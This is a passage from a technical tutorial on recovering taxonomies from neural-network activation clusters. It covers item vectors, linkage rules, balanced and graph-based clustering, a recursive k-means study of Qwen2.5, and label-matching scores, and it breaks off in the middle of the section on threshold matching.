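# Taxonomy recovery from activation clusters: matching, scoring and interpreting the result

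## What comparing clusters with a taxonomy tests

Taxonomy recovery is a method for studying how a neural network represents categories. A researcher gives the network items whose classification is already known, such as the names of animals and plants, and records the numbers the network computes internally for each one. A clustering algorithm then groups the items by the similarity of those numbers, without using category labels. If the groups, or the tree the algorithm builds from them, resemble the known classification, the researcher may conclude that the network represents the hierarchy. Biological classes, the lexical database WordNet and the families of human languages can serve as the known classification.

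How much such a resemblance shows depends on what was compared with what, and on which conclusion the researcher wants to draw.

### Activations, item vectors and trees

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce one activation per token at every layer. An activation with 150 numbers is a point in a space of 150 dimensions, so any two activations have a distance between them.

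In a language model the activation for a word also depends on the words before it. The word "dog" in two different sentences gives two different points. To compare dogs with oaks, a researcher needs a single vector for each, the item vector, and often gets it by averaging. If the word $w$ occurs in $n$ contexts, and the chosen layer produces the activation $h_i(w)$ in the $i$-th of them, the item vector is

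$$v(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i(w).$$

Clustering means putting nearby points into the same group. Some algorithms return a flat set of groups. Hierarchical clustering returns a tree, usually built from the bottom up. The algorithm starts with every item alone, joins the two closest, and repeats until a single group remains, so eight items take seven joins. After the first join, the algorithm needs distances between groups as well as between items. The rule for calculating these distances is called the linkage, and the choice of linkage can change the tree.

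A dendrogram is a drawing of this tree in which the height of each join shows how dissimilar the two joined groups are. The textbook page *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering* explains that reading up from the bottom reveals the order of the joins, and that getting separate groups requires cutting the hierarchy. A cut slices the dendrogram at one height, and each branch it crosses becomes a cluster. Higher cuts give fewer, broader clusters.

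The clustering algorithm returns a tree for any input. Even eight random points produce seven joins and a dendrogram, so the existence of a tree is not evidence about the network. The evidence has to come from the tree's agreement with a reference taxonomy that somebody drew up independently.

WordNet is a common choice of taxonomy. It groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general ones, so a program can find the lowest common ancestor of two nouns, the most specific category that contains both. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, documentation for a Python language-processing toolkit, gives carnivore as the lowest common ancestor of dog and cat. It also lists two parents for dog, canine and domestic animal, so WordNet is not strictly a tree, and a researcher who needs a tree has to decide which parent to keep.

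### Elman's network

The procedure goes back at least to *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), in which Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word of a text. A recurrent network reads one word at a time, and at each step it also receives a copy of its internal state from the previous step. A program generated the text's 10,000 sentences, each two or three words long, from templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun". The sentences ran together without breaks, forming a sequence of over 27,000 words from a vocabulary of 29.

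Each word entered the network as a string of 31 bits with one bit switched on, a different bit for each word. The code for "cat" had no more in common with the code for "mouse" than with the code for "smash". Anything the network represented about classes of words must therefore have come from the order in which words appeared.

After six passes through the text, Elman froze the network, ran the text through once more and saved the activations of the 150 hidden units at every word. He averaged these over all occurrences of each word, which gave 29 vectors, and clustered them. The dendrogram separated verbs from nouns. It divided the verbs into those that require a direct object, those that can take one but don't need it, and those that never take one. It separated animate nouns from inanimate ones, humans from animals, and large animals from small ones. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable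 things and edible things formed separate groups.

Elman described this hierarchy as "soft" and implicit, because some categories lie far apart in the space while others share properties and have less distinct boundaries. He also noted that nothing tied the categories to the world. For this network, "edible" is a pattern of positions in sentences, such as coming after "eat". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the hierarchical arrangement of concepts in modern language models to the same kind of source, namely which words occur together.

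A footnote in Elman's paper reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging alone might create the clusters. This is still one of the better objections to the method. A word's activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so their average activations will be similar even in a network that has learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all of the individual activations, over 27,000 of them, instead of their averages. He reports that the upper part of the tree kept its shape and that no occurrence of a word was placed in another word's branch.

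This makes it unlikely that averaging alone produced the tree. It doesn't quite settle whether learning did, because a single activation also carries traces of the preceding words. Clustering the activations of an untrained network would test this directly. In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" throughout a new set of sentences with "zog", a word the network had never received, and ran them through the frozen network. In the resulting dendrogram, "zog" had the same relation to the other words as "man" had before. Elman took this as a sign that the network predicts something like "man" in certain contexts, which seems right. But it also means that a word can get its place in the tree from the words around it, even when the network has stored nothing about the word itself.

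### Separable, nested, used

A good match between clusters and taxonomy may serve as support for three claims, and they differ a good deal in strength.

One thing the comparison tests is whether the categories are separable, meaning that items of the same category lie close enough together, and far enough from everything else, for an algorithm to group them without labels. This is a stricter test than training a classifier on the labels, because in a space with more dimensions than there are items, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, including a random one.

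A stronger claim is that the categories are nested as they are in the taxonomy. Whenever two items share a category that excludes a third, those two should join each other in the dendrogram before either joins the third. For example, dog and wolf should join before either joins cat, and dog and cat should join before either joins oak.

The strongest claim is that the model's outputs depend on the nesting. Given a new fact about dogs, such a model would extend it to wolves more readily than to cats, and to cats more readily than to oaks. Changing the part of the activation that carries the category would change how readily the model extends the fact to each of them.

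Agreement with one set of flat labels shows only that the clustering separates the labelled groups. Suppose the labels are canines, felines, trees and flowers, and a clustering into four groups reproduces them without error. Only one of the 15 ways to join four groups into a binary tree unites canines with felines and trees with flowers. A dendrogram that joined canines to trees first would get the same perfect score on the four labels. Repeating the comparison with the labels "animal" and "plant" would reveal the mistake, so flat comparisons at several levels do provide some evidence about nesting.

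Claims about nesting often rest on looking at the dendrogram. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents one for the animal classes in an image network. Its leaves are density peaks, regions where activations are concentrated. Mammals separate from other animals at the root, and more specific groups separate lower down. The paper describes the dendrogram as reproducing the taxonomy of a phylogenetic tree "to an astonishing degree". The likely reason, which the paper also gives, is that animals with similar genes tend to look alike. The match is evidence of nesting, but it is weaker evidence that the network represents descent, or biological classes as such, because grouping animals by appearance would produce much the same tree.

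A model can also represent a taxonomy's nested groups but use them poorly. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, in an appendix, an experiment with 26 animals in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers clustered the animals by the overlap between the sets of internal features that influenced the model's answers about them. The resulting tree was very accurate at the level of biological class but had notable mistakes at the order and family levels. Yet the model could not do the classification task perfectly, and attempts to steer its answers through those features worked poorly.

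*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares language models with versions that were also trained on images. For one pair of Qwen2.5 models, the similarities among the category vectors look much alike before and after the added training. If the title is right about what that training improves, two models with nearly the same geometry can differ in how well they apply taxonomic knowledge.

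For this reason it helps to measure behaviour separately. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught language models facts about eight invented entities, then clustered the activations to see whether the clusters recovered the taxonomy. They also checked whether a property the model had learned for one entity became more probable for its nearest relative than properties of more distant entities did. The clustering is evidence about whether the activations are nested like the taxonomy, and the transfer of properties is evidence about whether the model uses the taxonomy's relationships. Together they still do not show that the transfer depends on the geometry of the activations, which would require intervening on the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

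### An example with eight items

Consider eight nouns whose reference taxonomy has two levels of categories. The animals consist of canines (dog, wolf) and felines (cat, lion), and the plants consist of trees (oak, pine) and flowers (rose, tulip). Suppose that a researcher clusters the item vectors for these nouns and obtains a slightly different tree. With each pair of brackets standing for one join, the two trees are:

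```
Reference:  (((dog, wolf), (cat, lion)), ((oak, pine), (rose, tulip)))
Recovered:  (((dog, cat), (wolf, lion)), ((oak, pine), (rose, tulip)))
```

Both trees have the same top split and the same plant pairs, but the recovered tree pairs dog with cat and wolf with lion. This departs from biology but follows another sensible division, between domestic and wild animals. WordNet lists dogs under both canines and domestic animals.

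Animals and plants are clearly separable in these vectors, and so are trees and flowers, but canines and felines do not form clusters. A researcher who compares only the top split will therefore report perfect agreement and miss the disagreement among the four pairs. The recovered tree is as neatly nested as the reference, but it has two animal categories that the reference lacks.

A model whose dendrogram pairs dog with cat rather than wolf may still have a category of canines. The dendrogram can show only one nearest partner for dog, but the activations may well encode both that dogs are canines and that they are domestic. The distance between two vectors adds up all their differences, so the pairing depends on which of these distinctions contributes more to the total. To find out which one the model uses for a particular kind of question, a researcher could give it a new fact about dogs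 and see whether it extends the fact to wolves or to cats. The result might depend on whether the fact is about anatomy or veterinary bills.

"Domestic against wild" also needs some caution as an explanation, because four animals can split into two pairs in only three ways, and two of those have an obvious rationale. A pairing picked at random would therefore have a two-in-three chance of looking meaningful to someone who reads the tree first and names the categories afterwards. The biological taxonomy has the advantage that the researcher fixed it in advance.

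A complete study goes through these steps:

1. Choose the items and the reference taxonomy.
2. Record the activations at a chosen layer and reduce them to one item vector per item.
3. Choose a distance and a linkage, and build the dendrogram.
4. Cut the dendrogram where the comparison needs flat clusters, and match the clusters to category labels.
5. Score the agreement, at single levels of the taxonomy and over the whole tree.
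6. Compare the score with what chance and simpler explanations would produce.
7. Decide whether the result supports separability, nesting or use.

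## Choosing items, preparing activations and building the tree

Most decisions that shape a tree come before clustering. The researcher picks a reference taxonomy, a set of items, a layer and a way of turning activations into item vectors. Each choice can move items closer together or further apart for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

### The reference taxonomy and its items

WordNet covers tens of thousands of nouns, and its compilers began work long before today's language models existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit their activations. It has to be converted into a tree because some entries have more than one parent. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* describes a rule that keeps the parent furthest from the root and breaks ties alphabetically. For "dog", the rule keeps canine and drops domestic animal, because the path through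 canine also passes through carnivore and mammal. This choice is reasonable, but it means that pairing dog with cat will count as a mistake.

The same paper draws small binary trees at random from the converted hierarchy for its main experiments, with every possible tree equally likely. People who pick eight nouns by hand tend to think of clear cases such as dog, oak and rose, which produce clean dendrograms, and random sampling avoids this bias.

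Biological classification has a firmer basis than WordNet because it follows descent, but everyday categories often cut across it. Oaks and roses are both flowering plants and pines are not, so in a biological tree oak joins rose before either joins pine. A model that groups oak with pine matches the everyday division into trees and flowers but not descent. A language model may also have learned the taxonomy as a set of sentences, since encyclopaedias state that wolves are canines and that canines are mammals. A match with the biological tree therefore doesn't show whether the model learned the hierarchy this way or worked it out from the animals' other properties.

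With language families, the items are usually whole prompts. Checking which language a prompt is in is easy, but grouping the languages into families takes more care. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, sort languages into Romance, Germanic, Slavic, Semitic and "East Asian". The last group contains Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which are neighbours with a history of borrowing, but linguists do not place them in one family. Romance, Germanic and Slavic are branches of Indo-European, so a full family tree would join these three before adding the others.

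An invented taxonomy avoids most of these problems. The researcher makes up names and properties, decides which names share which properties, and trains a model on sentences that state them. The model cannot have read about the items before, and the researcher knows exactly how often each name occurred with each property. But because the researcher put the tree into the training data, recovering it shows that a network can learn this kind of hierarchy and gives little evidence about how an existing model represents real animals.

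In any taxonomy, the items' names can reveal how they are grouped. Language models split rarer words into pieces, so two words that share a piece share part of the model's input. Suppose a model splits "swordfish", "catfish" and "jellyfish" so that each ends in the piece "fish". All three may then cluster together, even though a jellyfish is not a fish. If a taxonomy has many names like these, spelling alone can produce a good score.

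Grouping by form is common. *Next Semantic Scale Prediction via Hierarchical Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists clusters of tokens from a model's vocabulary. One consists largely of common verbs, and another of words about government, school and business. But a cluster of 3,630 tokens contains the ends of words ("fter", "ople", "nder"), one of 1,993 contains mostly beginnings ("includ", "differe", "somet"), and two more contain capital letters and punctuation marks. The same problem can arise with languages. A network that grouped prompts by their characters would put some Japanese close to Chinese and keep Arabic apart from Hebrew.

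Sobotka and colleagues invented a taxonomy of eight entities. They gave every name two or three tokens and made sure that no two names end in the same token. They also made the entities at each level appear equally often with their properties. Each repetition of the experiment uses new names in new positions in the tree, so an accidental resemblance between two names cannot keep favouring the same category. Such resemblances do occur, as with the generated name "cokol", which is close to *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon.

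Unequal word frequency is harder to see. If the mammals in a study have common names and the insects have rare ones, a tree that reflects frequency will also separate mammals from insects. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, reduced this problem by taking the 6,000 most frequent nouns in a word list and keeping 5,000 for which they could find 50 sentences each. The remaining nouns still differ in frequency, but this selection removes words that rarely appear in a model's training data.

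### From activations to item vectors

The layer largely determines what kind of similarity the distances measure. The input to the first layer is a vector that is the same for a given token in every sentence. Schiekiera and colleagues leave it out because it reflects the word's identity more than its use. Later layers mix in more of the context. Sobotka and colleagues use layer 8 in both a 12-layer and a 16-layer model, citing earlier work in which middle layers carried more high-level meaning than the first or last ones.

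*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measures how strongly word identity persists by counting how many of each single activation's nearest neighbours belong to other occurrences of the same word. In early and middle layers, nearly all of them do. In the final layers, the share falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the texts with the most varied vocabulary, which is still far above what random neighbours would give. A researcher who clusters single activations from a middle layer should therefore expect the lower branches of the tree to be words, with any categories appearing only above them.

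A researcher can also try every layer and report only the one with the best match. With 30 layers, this gives up to 30 attempts at a good score, and the best will tend to look better than a layer chosen beforehand. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer in advance or reporting all layers.

When a word has several tokens, its activation can be taken from the last token or averaged over all of them. Sobotka and colleagues use the last token, which in most language models is the first position where the whole word has been processed, because these models process text from left to right. Schiekiera and colleagues average over all the word's tokens, which uses more positions but includes some where the model had processed only the beginning of the word. The last token is better when names begin alike, and the average is probably safer when they end alike.

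Context matters at least as much. Schiekiera and colleagues extract a vector for each word in four ways. One averages over 50 ordinary sentences containing the word, another uses a question about what the word means, and the other two use the prompts from their behavioural experiments. Ordinary sentences show the word in normal use, but the words before "wolf" differ from the words before "tulip", and those differences affect the vectors. A fixed prompt gives every item the same surroundings, but the result may depend on that one phrasing. Sobotka and colleagues therefore average over 12 sentence templates when they compare the similarity of entities at different depths of the taxonomy.

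Averaging over sentences also has an effect on distances that is easy to overlook. Let $\mu_a$ be the average activation of word $a$ over all the contexts in which it could occur, and let $S_a$ be the mean squared distance of its single activations from $\mu_a$. The researcher only has $n_a$ contexts for $a$ and $n_b$ for $b$. If these are independent random samples, the expected squared distance between the two item vectors is

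$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(a)-v(b)\rVert^2=\lVert \mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2+\frac{S_a}{n_a}+\frac{S_b}{n_b}.$$

The last two terms come from sampling and do not depend on how similar the words are. Suppose every pair of words has a true squared distance of 20 and $S$ is 100 for every word. Two words with 50 sentences each will have a squared distance of about 24, a word with 50 and a word with 5 about 42, and two words with 5 each about 60. The common words therefore form a cluster first and the rare ones join it later, although all the true distances are equal. Using the same number of sentences for every word, as Schiekiera and colleagues do, removes most of this bias.

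In image networks the items are often classes, and each class vector is an average over many pictures. The tree then has one leaf per class, so pictures of dogs can't end up on different branches, even if the network separates them poorly from pictures of wolves. The class labels fix the grouping at the lowest level, and the clustering is unsupervised only above it. Class averages are adequate for claims about nesting and much less noisy than single activations, but a claim that dogs and wolves are separable needs the single activations.

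The next decision is how to measure distance. Many studies use cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. The activations of a language model usually share a large component, which makes every pair look alike. For example, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of $99/101$, or about 0.98. Subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of $-1$.

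Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, combines this centring with length normalisation. With $\mu$ as the common centre, each activation $a$ becomes

$$\phi(a)=\frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert}.$$

Centring shifts all points equally, so it doesn't change the straight-line distances between them. Normalising vectors to unit length does change these distances, and the squared distance between two vectors then equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Straight-line distance and cosine similarity therefore rank all pairs from closest to farthest in the same order, which is convenient because some clustering algorithms assume straight-line distance.

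The centre depends on which activations are used to compute it. Rumbelow estimates it from a sample of the corpus, while Schiekiera and colleagues use the average of their 5,000 nouns. An average of only eight nouns is less stable. If six of them are animals, the average lies close to the animals, and subtracting it removes most of what animals have in common. Adding or dropping a few plants would then change the similarity between dog and cat.

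Some networks also have "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates with such large values that they dominate every distance. Rescaling each coordinate to the same spread prevents this, but it also enlarges coordinates that are mostly noise. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) reports its measurements of part of speech at the deepest layer both with and without rescaling, which seems the right response. The paper also points out that a hidden layer "is only meaningful relative to what reads it". Later parts of the network may amplify some directions and nearly ignore others, so standard distances may not match the differences the network uses.

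### Linkage

Agglomerative clustering works from the bottom up, joining the two closest groups at each step, so it needs a rule for the distance between groups. *From Logits to Hierarchies* (Palumbo, Vandenhirtz et al., 2024) defines the three simplest rules. Single linkage uses the smallest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, complete linkage uses the largest, and average linkage uses the mean over all such pairs.

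Ward linkage works with group averages. It joins the two groups whose union adds least to the total squared distance between items and the average of their own group. For groups $U$ and $V$ with averages $m_U$ and $m_V$, the added amount is

$$\Delta(U,V)=\frac{|U|\,|V|}{|U|+|V|}\,\lVert m_U-m_V\rVert^2.$$

The fraction in front penalizes joining two large groups. It is 25 for two groups of 50 items and just under 1 for a single item and a group of 50, so Ward linkage tends to join stray items to groups early and to produce groups of similar size. *Hierarchical clustering with OWA-based linkages, the Lance-Williams formula, and dendrogram inversions* (2023) gives a version of the Ward formula whose value is twice as large. It produces the same tree but with different join heights, so Ward heights from two programs may not be comparable.

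None of these rules requires going back to the original vectors after each join. As *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011) explains, a single update formula due to Lance and Williams covers all of them. When groups $i$ and $j$ join, the distance from the new group to any other group $k$ is

$$d(i\cup j,k)=\alpha_i\,d(i,k)+\alpha_j\,d(j,k)+\beta\,d(i,j)+\gamma\,|d(i,k)-d(j,k)|,$$

and the linkage determines the four coefficients. With $\alpha_i=\alpha_j=\tfrac12$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=-\tfrac12$, the right-hand side equals the smaller of the two old distances, which is single linkage. Changing $\gamma$ to $+\tfrac12$ gives the larger, which is complete linkage.

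Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, show how much the tree depends on the linkage rule. The gaps between neighbours are 1, 1.1 and 1.2, so all four linkages first join 0 and 1. Under single linkage, the distance from this pair to the point at 2.1 is 1.1. This is less than the 1.2 between 2.1 and 3.3, so 2.1 joins the pair, and 3.3 joins last. Under complete linkage, the distance from the pair to the point at 2.1 is measured from the far end, which gives 2.1, and under average linkage it is 1.6. Both exceed 1.2, so 2.1 joins 3.3 instead.

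| Linkage | Heights of the three joins | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1, 1.1, 1.2 | (((0, 1), 2.1), 3.3) |
| Complete | 1, 1.2, 3.3 | ((0, 1), (2.1, 3.3)) |
| Average | 1, 1.2, 2.2 | ((0, 1), (2.1, 3.3)) |
| Ward (squared scale) | 0.5, 0.72, 4.84 | ((0, 1), (2.1, 3.3)) |

The four points are almost evenly spaced and have no meaningful clusters, but most people would see two clear clusters in the dendrogram from complete linkage, because it joins two pairs at nearly three times the height of either. The gap between the pairs is 1.1, which is smaller than the gap of 1.2 inside the second pair. Single linkage shows the even spacing better because its three joins are at nearly the same height, but it also returns a tree with a definite order of nesting.

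Other clustering methods also impose structure on data that has none. A tree-building algorithm will nest points that have no hierarchy, and a partitioning algorithm will divide a uniform cloud of points into as many groups as its settings specify. The height at which branches join helps somewhat in judging whether a division is real, but it also depends on the linkage.

No linkage is right for every data set. Single linkage joins chains of neighbouring points, which produces clusters that *Digital Ecosystems* (2009) describes as "straggly or elongated". *Distributed Lance-William Clustering Algorithm* (2017) prefers complete linkage because its clusters are rounder. *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) holds that there is no best method and passes on the advice to use several together. That is good advice for taxonomy recovery, but agreement between linkages is weaker evidence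 than it looks, since three of the four linkages above agree on two clusters that aren't there.

A tree of classes can also be built from a network's outputs, without measuring distances. Palumbo and colleagues take a trained classifier, remove one class from the available answers, and see which remaining class receives most of the probability. In their illustration, pictures of dogs go mainly to "cat" once "dog" is unavailable, so dogs and cats merge. Repeating this step gives a full tree, and for a classifier trained on the ImageNet picture collection, the tree recovers parts of WordNet. The tree shows which classes the network would confuse, but the network's activations may be arranged differently.

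### Forced pairs and neighbour graphs

Hajiaghayi and Knittel (2021), in *Improved Hierarchical Clustering on Massive Datasets with Broad Guarantees*, propose Matching Affinity Clustering. In each round, the method divides the current groups into pairs so that the total average-linkage distance within pairs is as small as possible, and then joins each pair. Eight items become four groups, then two, then one. With six items, the first round joins only two pairs and leaves two items alone, which gives four groups, and later rounds pair all the groups. Hajiaghayi and Knittel prove that the clusters are equal in size when the number of items is a power of two, and that otherwise none is more than twice as large as another.

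The tree is therefore balanced whatever the data look like. For points at 0, 1, 2.1 and 20, the method pairs 2.1 with 20, because every other pairing has a larger total distance. Average linkage would merge 20 last. In tests by Hajiaghayi and Knittel, the method did best on data that were already balanced.

Sobotka and colleagues use balanced clustering for their eight entities because their reference taxonomy is balanced and ordinary agglomerative clustering generally produces unbalanced trees. This method fixes the tree's shape regardless of the activations, which makes a match easier to obtain. Eight labelled items can form 135,135 different binary trees, of which only 315 are balanced. A perfect match is still unlikely to be an accident, but it is not evidence that the activations themselves are balanced.

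Graph methods link each item to its $k$ nearest neighbours and then find communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few to the outside. The Leiden algorithm moves items between communities as long as this improves a measure of how far the internal links exceed what chance would give. It then treats each community as a single item and repeats. The resolution setting controls how finely it divides the graph. Leiden fixes a defect in an older algorithm, Louvain. In *From Louvain to Leiden*, Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) found that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected, with no path of links between some of their members, and proved that Leiden's communities are always connected.

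Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied the method to 500 prompts in each of 20 languages. They described each prompt by the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active units. Their default procedure rescales the feature values, reduces them to at most 200 dimensions, links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours and runs Leiden on the resulting graph. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 at chance and 1 when the clusters match the language labels perfectly. The graph method scored 0.315, Ward linkage 0.130 and k-means 0.118.

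The order was reversed on the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are without using labels. K-means scored highest of the three at 0.112, and the graph method scored lowest at 0.005. A researcher without labels who chose the algorithm with the highest silhouette score would have picked the one that matched the languages worst.

The advantage of the graph method also looks fragile. In a second run with 17 languages and 200 prompts for each, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried 18 combinations of settings, and the best adjusted Rand index was 0.031, about a tenth of the earlier figure. They attribute the drop to the smaller data set. The number of clusters, between 185 and 396, must also have contributed, since so many clusters split every language. But splitting can't explain the whole drop, because the clusters also mixed languages. If each cluster had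 held a single language, normalised mutual information, another of their scores, would have been above 0.6, and it never exceeded 0.175. All of these figures come from the model's layer 0, where shared characters and word pieces probably have the most influence.

### Recursive k-means

K-means builds a flat partition into a number of groups, $k$, that the researcher chooses:

1. Place $k$ centres among the points.
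2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its points.
4. Repeat the assignment and the move until nothing changes.

The procedure never increases the total squared distance from points to their centres, but it can stop before reaching the minimum. With the four points on the line and $k=2$, starting centres at 0 and 2.1 lead to the two pairs, with a total of 1.22. Starting centres at 1 and 3.3 lead to a group of three with 3.3 alone, with a total of 2.21, and reassigning points to their nearest centre doesn't lower it. Researchers usually run the algorithm from several starting positions and keep the best result.

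Applying k-means again inside each cluster builds a tree from the top down. This method can handle millions of points, for which a table of all pairwise distances would be impractically large. But each split is final, so if one near the top divides a category in half, no later step can reunite the halves. The algorithm also splits every cluster for as many rounds as the researcher asks, even clusters with no internal divisions.

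With very large collections, researchers may read the activations only once and update the cluster centres as they go. Rumbelow found that this often produced huge clusters containing most of the data, as their moving averages drifted towards the average of all the activations. Her method instead uses fixed activations as reference points, but this makes the clusters depend on the order in which activations arrive.

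### A tree of 2,048 clusters from Qwen2.5

In September 2026 an experimenter applied recursive k-means to nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model from Alibaba. The activations came from the first 512 tokens of documents from a sample of 50,000, excluding the first token of each document. The experimenter centred and normalised the activations and grouped a random million of them into 64 clusters. Five rounds of splitting each cluster in two then produced 2,048 clusters. Finally, the experimenter assigned every activation to the nearest of the 2,048 cluster centres.

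The experimenter had no reference taxonomy and named the clusters after they were formed, by reading examples from them. The first 64 clusters included adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones. The physical half then split into objects and spaces, and the other half into concepts and groups. This is a sensible small taxonomy, and its first split resembles WordNet's top-level division of nouns into physical and abstract entities.

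The verb cluster did not divide in this way. The forms "is", "was", "are" and "be" ended up on both sides of its first split. Elsewhere in the tree, the word "in" had three clusters: one for uses after verbs, one for medical text and one for the start of sentences. These are real differences in use, but they do not belong in a taxonomy of meanings. The experimenter acknowledges that the splits do not always form a hierarchy. Without a count over all 64 branches, we cannot tell whether the nouns or the verbs are more typical.

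To test whether the clusters were coherent, the experimenter gave another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token highlighted in each snippet. One set came from a single cluster, and the other took one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. Gemini had to pick the set that belonged together, and random guessing would have been right half the time. Over 500 trials, Gemini was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for the features of an SAE trained on the same layer.

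The experimenter cautions that the gap between 97% and 79% may largely reflect how many candidates the examples were chosen from. Each set contained the 20 best examples of its cluster or feature. With 64 clusters, there were about 161,000 candidates per cluster, so the judge saw roughly the top 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 features and only about 39 candidates per feature, so the judge saw about half of those candidates, including weak ones. Even with 2,048 clusters, the same pool would leave about 5,000 candidates per cluster.

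The test also provides little evidence about hierarchy. A cluster that consists of a single word can pass, because twenty snippets with "in" highlighted are easy to recognise as a set. The score was already near its ceiling at 64 clusters and barely improved with further splitting. Testing the tree would require measuring whether two halves of one cluster have more in common with each other than with clusters elsewhere in the tree, and comparing the result with a control such as shuffled labels or an untrained network.

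Finally, the experimenter tested whether the clusters affected the model's output. They replaced the activation at the last token of a prompt with a vector pointing towards the centre of a chosen cluster, keeping the original distance from the overall average. When a prompt ended in "import java", the beginning of a line of program code, the model normally continued with the name of a standard Java library. When the vector pointed towards the centre of a cluster for "org" in such lines, the model continued with libraries whose names begin with "org". Another prompt ended in "was". When the vector pointed towards the centre of a cluster for full stops at the end of sentences, the model continued with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

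These two examples are evidence that the model uses what the cluster centres encode, although they are too few to estimate a success rate. Both clusters are at the bottom level of the tree, and each corresponds to a particular token in a particular setting, so the examples don't show that the model uses the broader groups above them. The noun branch would be a better place to test this, for instance by moving an activation from the centre for physical things to the centre for abstract ones and checking whether the model's next words change to match.

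## Matching clusters to labels

A clustering algorithm numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so two runs of k-means can find the same groups but swap the numbers 1 and 2. A researcher has to decide which cluster stands for canines before counting how many canines the algorithm placed correctly.

Some scores don't require matching each cluster to a label. The adjusted Rand index checks, for every pair of items, whether the clusters and labels agree on grouping the two together. Normalised mutual information measures how much an item's cluster reveals about its label. Both scores stay the same if the clusters are renumbered. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses both to compare k-means clusters of language models' embeddings with categories drawn up by people.

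Computing accuracy requires matching clusters to labels, because an item can be counted as right or wrong only after its cluster is assigned a label. A confusion matrix, which shows how many items of each true label received each predicted label, also requires this matching.

### Majority and one-to-one matching

Suppose that 60 canines and 40 felines fall into three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Total |
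|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 30 | 28 | 2 | 60 |
| Felines | 0 | 2 | 38 | 40 |

Let $n_{kj}$ be the number of items in cluster $k$ that carry label $j$, and $N$ the number of items overall. The simplest rule gives every cluster its most common label and counts the items that carry it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j n_{kj}=\frac{30+28+38}{100}=0.96.$$

Purity is the fraction of items that have the most common label in their cluster. Several clusters can be assigned the same label, so splitting a cluster never lowers purity, and purity reaches 1 when every item is in its own cluster. A rare label may also not be assigned to any cluster. For example, a single cluster of 90 dogs and 10 wolves is labeled "dog" and scores 0.90, although the clustering doesn't separate dogs from wolves.

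One-to-one matching allows each label only one cluster. With $\pi(j)$ as the cluster assigned to label $j$, and a different cluster for every label, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\max_{\pi}\sum_j n_{\pi(j),j}=\frac{30+38}{100}=0.68.$$

Trying every assignment soon becomes impossible, since 20 clusters and 20 labels allow about $2.4\times10^{18}$ of them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly. It turns the counts into costs, here by subtracting each from 38, the largest, and adds an empty label to make the table square. It then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from the whole row, and does the same for the columns. These subtractions don't change which assignment is cheapest, because every assignment uses exactly one cell from each row and each column. The result is:

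| | Canine | Feline | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Cluster 3 | 36 | 0 | 10 |

No cost is negative, so an assignment that uses only zeros has the lowest possible total cost. Here it matches canine to cluster 1 and feline to cluster 3, and leaves cluster 2 without a label. When no complete assignment uses only zeros, the algorithm keeps shifting costs until one does.

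The two scores differ by 0.28 because of the 28 canines in cluster 2, which majority matching counts as right and one-to-one matching counts as wrong. If cluster 2 holds the wild canines, the algorithm has found a finer distinction than the one in the labels, and 0.68 is too low. If the researcher asked for as many clusters as there are labels, splitting one category usually means merging others, and one-to-one matching is the better rule. If a paper reports "clustering accuracy" without naming the rule, the figure could be either score.

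Matching can change scores that don't require matched labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando align each cluster with its closest language label before evaluation, because cluster identities are arbitrary. If this only renames clusters, the adjusted Rand index stays the same. But if clusters with the same label are then treated as one, the grouping changes. In the example, merging clusters 1 and 2 raises the index from 0.53 to 0.84. The merger relies on the labels, so 0.84 doesn't measure how well the algorithm's original clusters match them.

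### Threshold matching and coverage

Threshold matching accepts a cluster only if a set share $\theta$ of its members carry one label:

$$a_\theta(k)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_j n_{kj}/n_k\ge\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

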